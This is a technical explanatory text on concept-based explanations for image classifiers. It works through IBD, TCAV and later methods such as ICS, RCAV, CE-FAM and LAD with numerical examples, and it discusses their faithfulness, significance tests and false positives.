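The concepts are objects and parts from Broden. Zhou and colleagues left out colours, materials and the other categories because they wanted to explain the high-level features of the last convolutional layer. They also dropped concepts with fewer than ten images, which left 660 concepts and about 30,000 images.

Every concept has its own detector, a logistic classifier that takes one cell of the layer's grid as its input. In ResNet-18, the input is the vector $a$ of 512 activations in that cell, and the output is the probability that concept $c$ appears there:

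$$h_c(a) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(v_c \cdot a + d_c)$$

Training finds the 512 weights $v_c$ and the constant $d_c$. The sigmoid function converts the resulting score into a number between 0 and 1. For training labels, the researchers shrank the Broden masks to the size of the grid. They trained each detector independently because one cell can contain both "bed" and "pillow". Most concepts are rare, so a detector that always output "absent" would nearly always be right. The researchers therefore used 20 cells without the concept for every cell with it, and in five rounds they searched for the cells without the concept that the detector most easily confused with it.

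The weights $v_c$ point in the direction of increasing evidence for the concept. Their size depends on the details of training, so Zhou and colleagues subtract the mean and scale the vector to length 1 to get the concept vector $q_c$. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) notes that TCAV derives its concept vectors in the same way, but can do so at any layer and uses them for a different purpose.

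IBD discards the constant $d_c$, which sets the boundary between present and absent. A concept can therefore contribute to an image's score even if the concept's detector would classify it as absent.

### Writing a class as a sum of concepts

The next step approximates the class weight vector $w_k$ with concept vectors:

$$w_k = \beta_1 q_1 + \dots + \beta_n q_n + r$$

Each coefficient $\beta_i$ is the amount of its concept vector in the class vector, and $r$ is the remainder. For a given set of concepts, IBD picks the coefficients that make $r$ as short as possible, which is an ordinary least-squares problem.

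Zhou and colleagues added two restrictions to keep the result readable. The number of concepts should be small, and all coefficients must be positive, because people find "has a bed" easier to understand than "lacks a bathtub". A greedy search picks the concepts. It tries all 660, keeps the one that leaves the shortest residual vector, then tries each of the others alongside it, and repeats. Every time it adds a concept, it recalculates all the coefficients. This is fast but may miss the best combination.

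Because of the first restriction, IBD cannot give "bathtub" a negative coefficient if bathtubs lower the bedroom score, so the effect ends up in the residual. A concept can still contribute negatively to a particular image's score if the image's activations point away from the concept vector.

Once the class vector is split, the class score of an image with pooled activations $a$ splits in the same way:

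$$s_k = \beta_1\,(q_1 \cdot a) + \dots + \beta_n\,(q_n \cdot a) + r \cdot a + b_k$$

Each term $\beta_i\,(q_i \cdot a)$ is the contribution of one concept. The term $r \cdot a$ is the contribution of the residual.

### A worked example with two concepts

Suppose a layer has only three units. The class "bedroom" has the weights (3, 2, 1), and the two available concepts are "bed" = (1, 0, 0) and "window" = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The example leaves out the constant $b_k$ and the subtraction of the mean.

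| Concepts included | Coefficient of "bed" | Coefficient of "window" | Length of the residual vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| bed | 3 | – | 2.24 |
| window | – | 3.4 | 1.56 |
| bed and window | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

The greedy search picks "window" first, because that concept leaves the shorter residual. When it adds "bed", the coefficient of "window" falls from 3.4 to 2.5. The remaining residual vector is (0, 0, 1), which cannot be built from the two concepts.

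An image with the activations (2, 1, 3) has a class score of 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 11. Both concept vectors give a value of 2 for this image, so "bed" contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3 and "window" contributes 2.5 × 2 = 5. The residual contributes 1 × 3 = 3. These contributions are about 27%, 45% and 27% of the score.

These shares depend on the choice of concepts. If "bed" were the only concept, its coefficient would be 3 and its contribution 6, twice as much as with "window" in the list, even though the network and image are the same. This happens because the two vectors overlap in the first unit, and the fit divides that unit's weight between them. A statement such as "the bed accounts for 27% of the score" is therefore only meaningful together with the rest of the list.

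The size of this effect depends on the angle between the concept vectors. If they are at a right angle, adding one concept leaves the other's coefficient unchanged. In the example, the angle is 53 degrees. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, trained IBD's 660 vectors for a ResNet-18 and found an average angle of 85.7 degrees and a minimum of 45.5. The effect is therefore slight for most pairs, but it can be larger than in the example for the most similar concepts.

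The residual's share also varies from image to image. The search minimises the length of the residual vector, which depends only on the class. For an image with the activations (2, 1, 0), the residual's share would be zero under the same decomposition, because the third unit's activation is zero.

### From contributions to heatmaps

So far each contribution is a single number. As with CAM, applying the weights before averaging turns it into a heatmap, and the total stays the same because both steps are linear. With $A(x,y)$ for the vector of all activations in one cell of a 7 by 7 grid,

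$$\beta_i\,(q_i \cdot a) = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{x,y} \beta_i\,\big(q_i \cdot A(x,y)\big).$$

The values inside the sum are the concept's heatmap, and their mean is its contribution.

In the three-unit example, suppose the image has two cells whose activations average to (2, 1, 3):

| | Left cell | Right cell | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | (4, 0, 2) | (0, 2, 4) | (2, 1, 3) |
| Map for "bed" | 6 | 0 | 3 |
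| Map for "window" | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Map for the residual | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Sum, equal to the CAM heatmap | 14 | 8 | 11 |

The maps add up to the CAM heatmap in every cell. However, the map for "window" is brighter in the left cell, where all the activation for "bed" is, because the "window" vector includes some of the first unit. When two concept vectors overlap, the heatmap of one concept can highlight the location of the other.

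Zhou and colleagues describe CAM and Network Dissection as the two extreme cases of their method. CAM leaves the class vector whole and draws one map. An explanation built from Network Dissection uses single units as its directions for every class.

### Networks with several final layers

AlexNet and VGG16 have several layers between the last convolutional layer and the class scores, so a class has no fixed weight vector for IBD to decompose. For these networks, IBD instead decomposes the averaged gradient from Grad-CAM, which measures how much a small change in each unit's activation would change the class score.

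The gradient depends on the image, so each image gets its own decomposition. Two photographs that a network classifies as "bedroom" may have different concepts in their lists, and different coefficients for the concepts they share. The contributions add up to the total of the Grad-CAM map, but in a nonlinear network this total need not equal the class score, because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes.

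### What IBD showed about the networks of 2018

Zhou and colleagues tested the concept detectors on four networks trained on Places365. They measured mean average precision, which is 1 if every detector ranks all cells with its concept above all cells without it. AlexNet reached 0.625, VGG16 0.691, ResNet-18 0.784 and ResNet-50 0.804. Linear classifiers thus detected objects and parts more accurately from the activations of the newer networks.

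The coefficients can be compared between networks without using an image. "Shoe" was an important concept for the class "shoe shop" in all four networks. VGG16 also had "boot" and "price tag", while AlexNet had "glass" and "check-in desk". For this comparison, the researchers replaced the final layers of AlexNet and VGG16 with average pooling and retrained the networks, so the results describe modified versions of both.

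The paper's opening example is a photograph of a topiary garden, where gardeners have cut hedges into shapes:

| Component | Share of the class score |
|---|---|
| hedge | 20.99% |
| palm | 7.57% |
| tail | 6.60% |
| brush | 5.72% |
| sculpture | 5.17% |
| sheep | 4.53% |
| flower | 3.44% |
| residual | 45.97% |

"Hedge", "sculpture" and "flower" make sense. "Tail" and "sheep" may reflect hedges shaped like animals, or they may be detector errors.

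In other examples, VGG16 classified a crosswalk and a market correctly, but "airplane" was among the main contributions for the crosswalk and "sofa" for the market. ResNet-18 made the same predictions with more relevant concepts. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that VGG16 may sometimes be right for the wrong reasons. Both networks misclassified a photograph of a recreation room with playing cards on a table. ResNet-18 predicted "art school", with contributions from "hand", "paper" and "drawing", and VGG16 predicted "cafeteria", with contributions from "table", "chair" and "map".

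The explanations of the recreation room are convincing because playing cards might resemble drawings or maps. The explanation of the crosswalk is harder to interpret. Photographs of airplanes often include tarmac, so an airplane detector may partly respond to tarmac, which a crosswalk also has. In that case, VGG16 would be using a sensible feature that had been given the wrong name. This is more likely because the detectors for VGG16 were less accurate than those for the ResNets. One could test it by removing the road surface from the photograph and checking whether "airplane" still contributes.

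### How faithful is an explanation with a large residual?

With 660 concepts, the mean residual for ResNet-50 was 65.9%, so the named concepts accounted for only about a third of an average score. The topiary garden and the living room had smaller residuals, 46% and 40%. Zhou and colleagues report the average as a limitation and attribute it to concepts missing from Broden. They add that a network may use visual features for which people have no concept, so even a vast dictionary might leave a residual. IBD's design probably also contributes, since its dictionary has no colours or materials and the residual absorbs all negative coefficients.

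The same paper calls each explanation faithful to the network because it accounts for the whole score and includes a residual for the part the concepts don't explain. The arithmetic is correct, but an exact sum can't show that the network relies on the named concepts. Replacing "window" in the worked example with an arbitrary direction would still give an exact sum, because the fit would produce a coefficient for that direction and the residual would make up the difference.

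A large residual can also hide the reason for a prediction. In the worked example, the named concepts contribute 8 points to "bedroom" and the residual 3. Suppose that for "hotel room" the named concepts contribute 8.5 and the residual 1. The network predicts "bedroom" by 11 to 9.5, but "hotel room" would score higher on the named concepts alone. A user who sees only "bed" and "window" would learn what supports the prediction but would not know that the residual decided it. Such cases may well be common when the residual averages two thirds of the score.

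Even a small or zero residual would still be weak evidence about which concepts matter. ResNet-18's activation space has 512 dimensions, so 660 concept vectors can usually reproduce any class vector exactly if the decomposition allows negative coefficients and uses enough concepts.

That kind of evidence requires changing the input or the activations. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) tested IBD's concept vectors on seven scene classes of a Places365 ResNet-18. They split each explanation into four parts, removed the image patches that each part ranked highest, and measured how quickly the class score fell. A lower result means the parts point to different regions that the network needs. The result was 3.60 without any split, 3.23 with random directions and 2.57 with IBD's concept vectors. The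 researchers' own method, which searches for directions that contribute strongly to the class but doesn't name them, had the best result, 2.16.

IBD's lead over random directions, 0.66, exceeds the largest error bar, 0.40, so its vectors separate regions that matter to the network. The gap between IBD and the best method is about as large as that error bar. Chormai and colleagues used a different technique to draw the heatmaps, so the test supports the concept vectors more than the complete method. The test also can't show whether the names are right, since a well-placed map would score the same under a wrong name.

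### Finding the directions without labels

IBD needs pixel labels for every concept, but a 2023 method by Doumanoglou and colleagues learns the directions from unlabelled images. It relies on the observation that a patch showing part of a red car matches the concepts "car" and "red" but not "plane", "sky" or "white". If the axes of activation space corresponded to concepts, each patch would therefore activate only a few of them.

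Doumanoglou and colleagues search for a rotation of the activation space that has this property by learning a set of perpendicular axes, with a threshold that separates "active" from "inactive". The training penalises patches that activate many axes, but this penalty alone allows trivial solutions, such as axes that are never active. Further penalties therefore require at least one clearly active axis per patch and a minimum number of patches for each axis. Without the penalty for rarely active axes, the result was less interpretable than the ordinary units by one of the researchers' two measures. Network Dissection then labels the new axes in the same way as units.

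In a direct comparison with IBD on a ResNet-18 and a VGG16, the new axes scored higher on total overlap with labelled concepts, which adds up the IoU of all the axes. IBD did better when each concept counted only once, especially on ResNet-18. The results differ because several of the new axes can have the same name, whereas IBD learns exactly one direction per concept. Doumanoglou and colleagues see IBD's single direction per concept as a possible weakness, since a network may represent one concept along several directions. However, axes that share a name leave fewer axes for other concepts, and IBD also had 660 vectors, compared with 512 for the new method.

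Axes at right angles stop the coefficients from shifting. If "window" were (0, 1, 0) in the worked example, "bed" would have the coefficient 3 and "window" 2, whichever other concepts were in the list. A complete set of 512 axes would also leave no residual, but the unexplained part would reappear as axes with poor labels or none. The researchers acknowledge that right angles also don't suit concepts that go together, such as a car and its wheels.

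*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) takes a related approach but splits the activations instead of the class weights. Each concept can cover several dimensions, and everything outside the concepts forms one more component. The split is therefore complete and unique, and each component has its own heatmap.

### Detecting a concept and measuring its effect

IBD uses the same vector to detect a concept and to measure its effect on the class. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, argue that these tasks require two different directions. A small example shows why. Suppose the activations in a cell are

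$$\alpha\,(1, 0) + \beta\,(1, 1),$$

where $\alpha$ is the amount of a concept and $\beta$ the amount of something unrelated. A good detector must ignore $\beta$, so it needs the direction (1, −1), which gives exactly $\alpha$. But when the amount of the concept increases, the activations move in the direction (1, 0).

If a class has the weights (2, 2), each additional unit of the concept raises its score by 2. But the class vector is at right angles to the detector's direction, so IBD would give the concept a coefficient of zero and assign its whole effect to the residual. Some of IBD's large residuals may come from this mismatch rather than from missing concepts.

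The 2025 method learns a pair of directions for each concept, again without labels. For networks that end in average pooling, it then computes the contribution of concept $i$ in patch $p$ as a product:

$$(w_k \cdot \hat{s}_i)\,(\hat{v}_{p,i} - \hat{v}^{\,b}_{p,i})$$

The first factor is how much the class score rises as the concept gets stronger, measured along the direction $\hat{s}_i$ in which the network encodes the concept. The second is the amount of the concept in the patch compared with a baseline, an artificial set of activations that lies on every detector's decision boundary. The resulting heatmaps have positive and negative values, so they can show evidence against a class. They account for the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score, except for a correction term and a residual.

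Doumanoglou and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with three known concepts, and it recovered both the detectors and the encoding directions. Because the data followed the model that the method assumes, this shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. On real networks, its directions often scored substantially higher on interpretability measures than those from standard techniques such as principal component analysis.

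### Names from language models

Concepts found without labels still need names, and Network Dissection can only supply names from Broden. Two recent methods use the image-text model CLIP to make named heatmaps for any concept a user can put into words.

*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) trains a small network to convert the classifier's activations into CLIP's representation of the image. The similarity between this representation and the text "fish" is the score for that concept, and the gradients of the score give a heatmap, as in Grad-CAM. To measure the concept's contribution to the class, the method masks the channels most important to the concept and records how far the class score falls.

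On Broden images, 24.7% of CE-FAM's heatmaps for a ResNet-50 matched the labelled region well, compared with 19.9% for CLIP-Dissect and 11.4% for WWW, another method that links concepts to single units. These figures count the best of up to four candidate maps. With only the top candidate, CE-FAM's figure was 14.9%. Most of its maps therefore do not match the labelled region well, which is a reason to be cautious about any named heatmap whose location nobody has checked.

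The contributions are even harder to check, because nobody knows the correct values. Kuroki and Yamasaki consider this an open problem, but they do report one intervention. The classifier had mistaken an indigo bunting, a blue bird, for a goldfinch, and "yellow" had a large negative contribution to the correct class. When they covered the yellow regions, the prediction changed to "indigo bunting".

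Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, introduce Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), which leaves the classifier unchanged and needs no labelled concepts. It has four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, proposes 25 short visual concepts for each class, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for "cat". Filters remove the class name and near-duplicates.
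2. For every training image, the method draws a small red circle at each position of a grid, usually 7 by 7. CLIP measures how well the image with the circle matches each concept. This gives a rough map for every concept.
3. The method collects the classifier's activations for all cells in a matrix $\bar{A}$, with one row per cell and one column per unit, and approximates it as $\bar{A} \approx S W^{\top}$. The matrix $S$ contains the maps from CLIP and stays fixed. The method learns only $W$, which describes each concept as a non-negative mixture of units.
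4. For a new image, $W$ stays fixed, and the method calculates how much of each concept every cell needs to reproduce the activations. These amounts form the named heatmaps.

Earlier methods such as ICE, CRAFT and FACE learn both matrices, so their concepts have no names. LAD ties each concept to a name from the start, but it computes the heatmap for a new image from the classifier's activations, not from CLIP.

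LAD also gives each concept a percentage, but unlike the percentages in IBD, it does not depend on the class weights. It measures the concept's share in reproducing the activations. Suppose two concepts each account for half of the activations, but the class has a weight of zero for the second. LAD would give both 50%, although the first is responsible for the whole class score. LAD's percentages also add up to 100% by definition, so they cannot show a residual.

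Akash and colleagues therefore test separately whether the concepts matter. They measure how well the prediction recovers when they add the top concepts (insertion) and how much it worsens when they remove them (deletion). Higher scores are better on both.

| Method | ImageNet: insertion | ImageNet: deletion | Places365: insertion | Places365: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
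| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.887 | 0.631 |

The ImageNet results are for a ResNet-34 on 500 classes, and the Places365 results are for a ResNet-50 on 364 classes. LAD was best at insertion and FACE at deletion. Unlike FACE, which can use any direction that affects the prediction, LAD can only use directions that fit its named concepts. With 50 concepts per class instead of 25, LAD's deletion score on ImageNet rose to 0.953, but the explanations were longer.

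When Akash and colleagues let the method learn $S$ as well, the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. The maps from CLIP thus lead the method to directions that the classifier uses, in addition to supplying names. This doesn't prove that each name is correct. A control with deliberately wrong names would separate the benefit of the words from the benefit of using any fixed set of maps.

These numbers don't show how LAD compares with IBD, since the other methods in the benchmark don't name their concepts. But LAD has clear practical advantages. It needs no pixel labels, and its vocabulary can include "maple neck" for an electric guitar or "drusen-like structures" for a photograph of the retina. Drusen are yellow deposits typical of age-related macular degeneration, and the heatmap covered them in the example shown. On retinal images, LAD had a deletion score of 0.954, compared with 0.863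 for FACE.

On photographs of skin lesions, the deletion score was only 0.418, though still higher than for the other methods. Most heatmaps fell on the border of the lesion or the surrounding skin, not the interior, where dermatologists look for the most important signs. Removing these concepts left much of the evidence in place, so the predictions changed little.

The method also failed on a vision transformer. It reproduced the activations well, but the deletion score was 0.02, and the map for an elephant's "large ears" covered the whole head. The low score is partly an artefact, because this network predicts from a separate summary vector that the test left intact. The diffuse maps are a separate problem. IBD and LAD both assume that a cell's activations represent what is at that place in the image, but a transformer mixes information from the whole image in every layer.

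## How does TCAV score a concept for a whole class, and when does the score mislead?

Kim and colleagues designed TCAV so that people with little machine learning experience can test concepts they choose without retraining the network.

### From example images to a score

To find out whether "striped" matters for the class "zebra", a user goes through five steps:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images.
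2. Choose a layer $l$, run both sets through the network, and store the activations $f_l(x)$ of each image $x$. For a convolutional layer, join the activation maps of all units into one long vector.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. Its boundary is a flat surface in activation space. The concept vector $v_C$ has length 1, stands at right angles to this surface (it is the surface's normal) and points towards the concept images.
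4. For each zebra photograph, compute how fast the "zebra" score rises or falls when the activations move in the direction of $v_C$.
5. Report the fraction of zebra photographs for which the score rises.

The quantity in step 4 is a directional derivative, which Kim and colleagues call conceptual sensitivity. With $h_k$ for the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into the score for class $k$, it is

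$$S_C(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C) - h_k(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C.$$

The TCAV score for the set $X_k$ of images in the class is

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_C(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

The TCAV score uses only the sign of each sensitivity. Suppose four zebra photographs have sensitivities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and −4. Three of them are positive, so the score is 0.75, even though the average sensitivity is −0.9. A sensitivity of zero counts the same as a negative sensitivity.

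These sensitivities measure the effect of adding a little more of the concept, whereas IBD's contributions describe an image as it is. A photograph can therefore count towards the TCAV score for a concept it doesn't show.

### What the original study found in two ImageNet classifiers

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to the ImageNet classifiers GoogLeNet and Inception V3. As expected, "red" was important for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. Other results pointed to biases. "Female" was highly relevant to "apron", and one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball", although neither network had any training labels for gender or race. "Arms" was the most important of the concepts tested for "dumbbell", which agrees with earlier work in which a network's generated picture of a dumbbell included an arm holding it.

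The accuracy of the linear classifier in step 3 also shows whether a layer's activations contain the concept at all. Accuracy was high throughout the network for colours and rose in later layers for objects. The researchers also sorted photographs by their similarity to a concept vector to check what the vector represented. With a vector for "CEO", the most similar pictures of stripes were pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the example images.

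Similar concepts often have similar vectors, so "brown hair" and "black hair" may both get a high score for the same class. Relative TCAV separates them by training the linear classifier on one concept against the other instead of against random images. With more than two concepts, the classifier separates each one from a mixture of all the others, such as striped images from a mixture of dotted and meshed ones. The result only ranks the chosen concepts against one another, so "striped" may rank above "dotted" even if neither matters much to the class.

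### Two versions of the significance test

A linear classifier can partly separate even two sets of random images, so meaningless image sets also produce a concept vector and a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues therefore train the concept vector many times, typically 500, each time with different random images. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the score did not differ significantly from 0.5.

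The published code tests a concept's scores against those of vectors trained on random images instead of against 0.5, as Schrouff, Baur and colleagues point out in *Best of both worlds* (2021). This can change the result, because the random vectors' scores don't always average 0.5. If they average 0.7 for some class and layer, a concept with a score of 0.7 passes the test in the paper but fails the one in the code. Anyone comparing published TCAV results therefore needs to know which test the researchers used.

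With 500 runs, the t-test also detects very small effects. Suppose 300 runs give a score of 1 and 200 give a score of 0. The average is 0.6, more than four standard errors above 0.5, so the concept passes the test even though two runs in five give the opposite result.

### Why the score can only be 0 or 1 in a linear last layer

Scores of exactly 0 and 1 are common in late layers for a mathematical reason. After the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, the class score is just a weighted sum of the pooled activations $a$, so its gradient is the class weight vector:

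$$\nabla h_k(a) = w_k \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad S_C(x) = w_k \cdot v_C.$$

The image $x$ no longer appears on the right-hand side, so every image has the same sensitivity. The TCAV score is therefore 1 if $w_k \cdot v_C$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Using the 7 by 7 activation maps instead of the pooled values makes no difference, because averaging is also linear. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) describe the same effect and report that scores moved further from neutral in layers closer to the output.

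The three-unit example from IBD shows how much information the TCAV score loses. The class "bedroom" has weights (3, 2, 1). The concept vector (1, 0, 0) for "bed" gives a sensitivity of 3 and a TCAV score of 1. A vector (0.6, −0.8, 0) for another concept gives a sensitivity of only 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2, but its TCAV score is also 1. If a new set of random images turns this second vector by less than four degrees, to about (0.55, −0.84, 0), the sensitivity becomes −0.03 and the score drops to 0.

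In such a layer, an average of 0.8 over many runs means that 80% of the concept vectors raise the score of every image and the other 20% raise it for none, not that the concept helps in 80% of the images. The derivation applies to the logit. The derivative of the class probability can vary between images even in the last layer, because the softmax is not linear.

### The caption experiment

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image. Each network's training images had a different noise level, which was the chance that a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption. At 0%, every cab photograph had the word "cab" at the bottom, while at 30%, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word instead. Each network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption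 or both.

The researchers then tested every network on images without captions. A network's accuracy should drop if it relies on the caption rather than the picture. This test gives only an approximate ground truth, because a network that stays accurate without captions might still use them when they are present.

The TCAV test used two concept vectors per class, one trained on the class's images and the other on captions whose surrounding pixels had been shuffled. All four networks recognised cabs mainly by the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture was high in each. For cucumbers, some networks relied more on the caption. As the noise increased, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture rose. The TCAV scores thus closely matched the approximate ground truth.

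The same study tested whether people could get this information from saliency maps, which are heatmaps of how much each pixel affects the class score. Fifty Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each did six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two types of saliency map. All six tasks for a given worker were about a single network, trained with either 0% or 100% noise. In each task, the worker saw four images with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and the caption on 10-point scales, and rated their own confidence on a 5-point scale.

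The maps correctly conveyed the more important concept only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, the ratings showed either no significant difference or the wrong order. Workers were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one of the two types of map led workers to the right concept, the other did not.

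These workers never saw TCAV scores. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, a later review that Kim co-wrote, says that users with TCAV scores were "almost always" right, but the 2018 paper reports no such group and compares TCAV directly with the ground truth. The experiment therefore supports the accuracy of the scores in a simple case and shows that people misread the saliency maps, but it provides no evidence on how well people understand TCAV.

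### A classifier for diabetic retinopathy

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that threatens sight. The network assigns each photograph of the retina a level from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors determine the level from signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment.

For level 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors associate with it and low for an unrelated one. For level 1, the scores were high for the expected signs and also for a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2. The network often made the matching mistake of grading level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the network to give this type of aneurysm less weight at level 1.

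The agreement between the score and the error is encouraging because it suggests a possible cause, which a table of wrong predictions wouldn't reveal. But the two signs may have similar concept vectors, in which case the high score would be a side effect of that similarity. The researchers did not test whether changing the network's use of the sign would remove the errors.

### Unused concepts with significant scores

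Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether the single bar in a noisy image was vertical or horizontal. The bar was either red or green, but its colour was unrelated to the correct answer. The network reached 100% accuracy on new images, so it did not need to use colour. Yet the colour concept had a significant TCAV score in two of the network's three layers. Its influence was positive in the first two layers and negative in the third.

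The colour sensitivities were much smaller than those for orientation, but the TCAV score doesn't reflect this difference because it uses only their signs. The network's activations contain colour, so the linear classifier finds a direction for it. That direction is unlikely to be at exactly a right angle to everything that affects the prediction, and even a tiny overlap can give the sensitivities for all images the same sign.

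An irrelevant concept should ideally score 0.5. In these experiments, it usually scored near 0 or 1, and retraining the vector on resampled images could flip the score from one extreme to the other. The same thing happened with larger networks on photographs of objects pasted onto scenes, where the researchers knew whether each network had learned to recognise the object or the scene.

Pfau and colleagues tested TCAV for false positives in GoogLeNet by pairing classes with seemingly unrelated concepts (great white sharks with textures, and aprons with colours). TCAV with a t-test found a significant effect in every layer they tested, a false positive rate of 100%. They propose instead a permutation test that shuffles the labels of the concept images, trains new vectors on them, and counts how often these meaningless vectors score at least as far from neutral as the real one.

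They also changed the score. Their method, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), moves the activations a fixed distance along the concept vector and measures the actual change in the class probability. The false positive rates for sharks, before any correction for multiple tests, show the effect of both changes:

| Significance test | TCAV's sensitivity | RCAV's measured change |
|---|---|---|
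| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| comparison with random directions | 80% | 40% |
| permutation test | 60% | 13% |

After correction, RCAV with the permutation test had no false positives for either pair. It isn't certain that GoogLeNet ignores texture when classifying sharks, so some "false" positives may be real. Even so, a test in which every result is significant can't show which concepts matter to the model.

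Pfau and colleagues ran a second experiment with a better ground truth. They trained a network on microscope images of lymph nodes in which they had raised the contrast of all cancerous tissue. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how much the prediction moved. RCAV correctly identified which of two images was more sensitive to contrast in 92% of pairs. TCAV's sensitivities did so in 45% of pairs in the same layer and about 70% in later ones. This experiment tests single images, which Kim and colleagues did not design TCAV to explain, but the fraction in a TCAV score is calculated from these same sensitivities.

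### Integrated conceptual sensitivity as a repair

A small sensitivity can also hide an important concept. If the network is already almost certain of "zebra", more stripes can hardly raise the probability, even if stripes were the reason for it. Schrouff and colleagues therefore compare each image with a baseline, such as a black image, and add up the effect of the concept on the way from one to the other. With $a$ for the activations of the image and $a'$ for those of the baseline, their integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) is

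$$\mathrm{ICS}_C(x) = \big((a - a') \cdot v_C\big) \int_0^1 \nabla h_k\big(a' + t(a - a')\big) \cdot v_C \, dt.$$

The first factor is how much more of the concept the image has than the baseline. The integral is the average sensitivity along the straight line from the baseline to the image. Their product is an effect size for one image, and averaging it over many images gives a score for the class.

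For the last layer of a network with two classes, and a baseline for which the network gives both a probability of 0.5, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{ICS}_C(x) = \cos^2\theta \,\,(p(x) - 0.5),$$

where $p(x)$ is the predicted probability and $\theta$ the angle between the concept vector and the class weights. A concept at an angle of 80 degrees contributes at most 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015. TCAV would give it a score of 1, the same as a concept that coincides with the class weights, and at 100 degrees it would give a score of 0.

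In the experiment with coloured bars, the ICS was close to zero for colour. For orientation, it was about 0.5 for vertical bars and −0.5 for horizontal ones, the extremes the formula allows.

For the ImageNet class "basketball", the TCAV scores were 1 for "ball", "hoop", "floor" and "jersey", 0.91 for race and 0.85 for gender. ICS ranked "ball" first, then "hoop", then "floor" and "jersey", and its scores for race and gender were no different from those of vectors trained on shuffled labels. Schrouff and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the network is unbiased. ICS also scores single images, and in a user study these scores helped people predict the classifier's output.

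The repair has costs. The result depends on the baseline, and no baseline suits every case. ICS also needs better concept vectors than TCAV does. When the researchers had few concept images for a wide layer, some scores shrank to below 0.1%, because many different directions can separate a small number of images. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the concept images helped in most layers. One of their baselines avoids the integral by simply moving the activations a distance $\lambda$ backwards along the concept vector:

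$$\mathrm{ICS}_C(x) = h_k(a) - h_k(a - \lambda v_C).$$

This version is almost the same as RCAV, except that it removes some of the concept instead of adding it.

### What a concept vector stands for

Better scores don't help if the vector represents something other than the concept it is named after. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) examined three ways this happens, mostly with Elements, an artificial dataset of coloured and patterned shapes. They chose the shapes, colours and textures that define each class, so they knew which concepts an accurate network should use.

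One problem is that concept vectors from different layers have different effects. A vector from an earlier layer is equivalent to one from a later layer only if moving the activations along the first, then passing them through the layers in between, gives the same activations as moving along the second. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this can hold for all inputs only if the layers in between compute a linear function, plus at most a pattern that repeats exactly each time the activations shift by the earlier layer's concept vector. Real networks are very unlikely to meet this condition.

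TCAV scores for the same concept and class can contradict each other across layers. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although the network encoded shapes well in both. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, "striped" appeared to matter for tigers and leopards in the penultimate layer tested but not in earlier ones.

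To measure how common this is, the researchers counted how many layers gave a concept a score on the same side of the random-vector score. Their measure is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they are evenly split. It averaged 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on ImageNet. Even splits made up only 5.5% and 2.1% of cases, respectively, but the measure was 0.5 or lower in 23% and 14%. A three-to-one split among four layers gives a value of 0.5. Contradictions are uncommon, but frequent enough that relying on a single layer is risky.

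A concept's vector can also be entangled with another concept. In one version of the Elements dataset, triangles were the only red shapes, and the vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more similar. "Red" then had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", whose definition does not involve colour. Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network used "red", because it classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly. This is plausible but not certain, since a network could use red as extra evidence of a triangle without making mistakes. The high score doesn't show whether the network did so. The researchers recommend comparing the concept vectors with one another before interpreting the scores, to see which concepts have entangled vectors.

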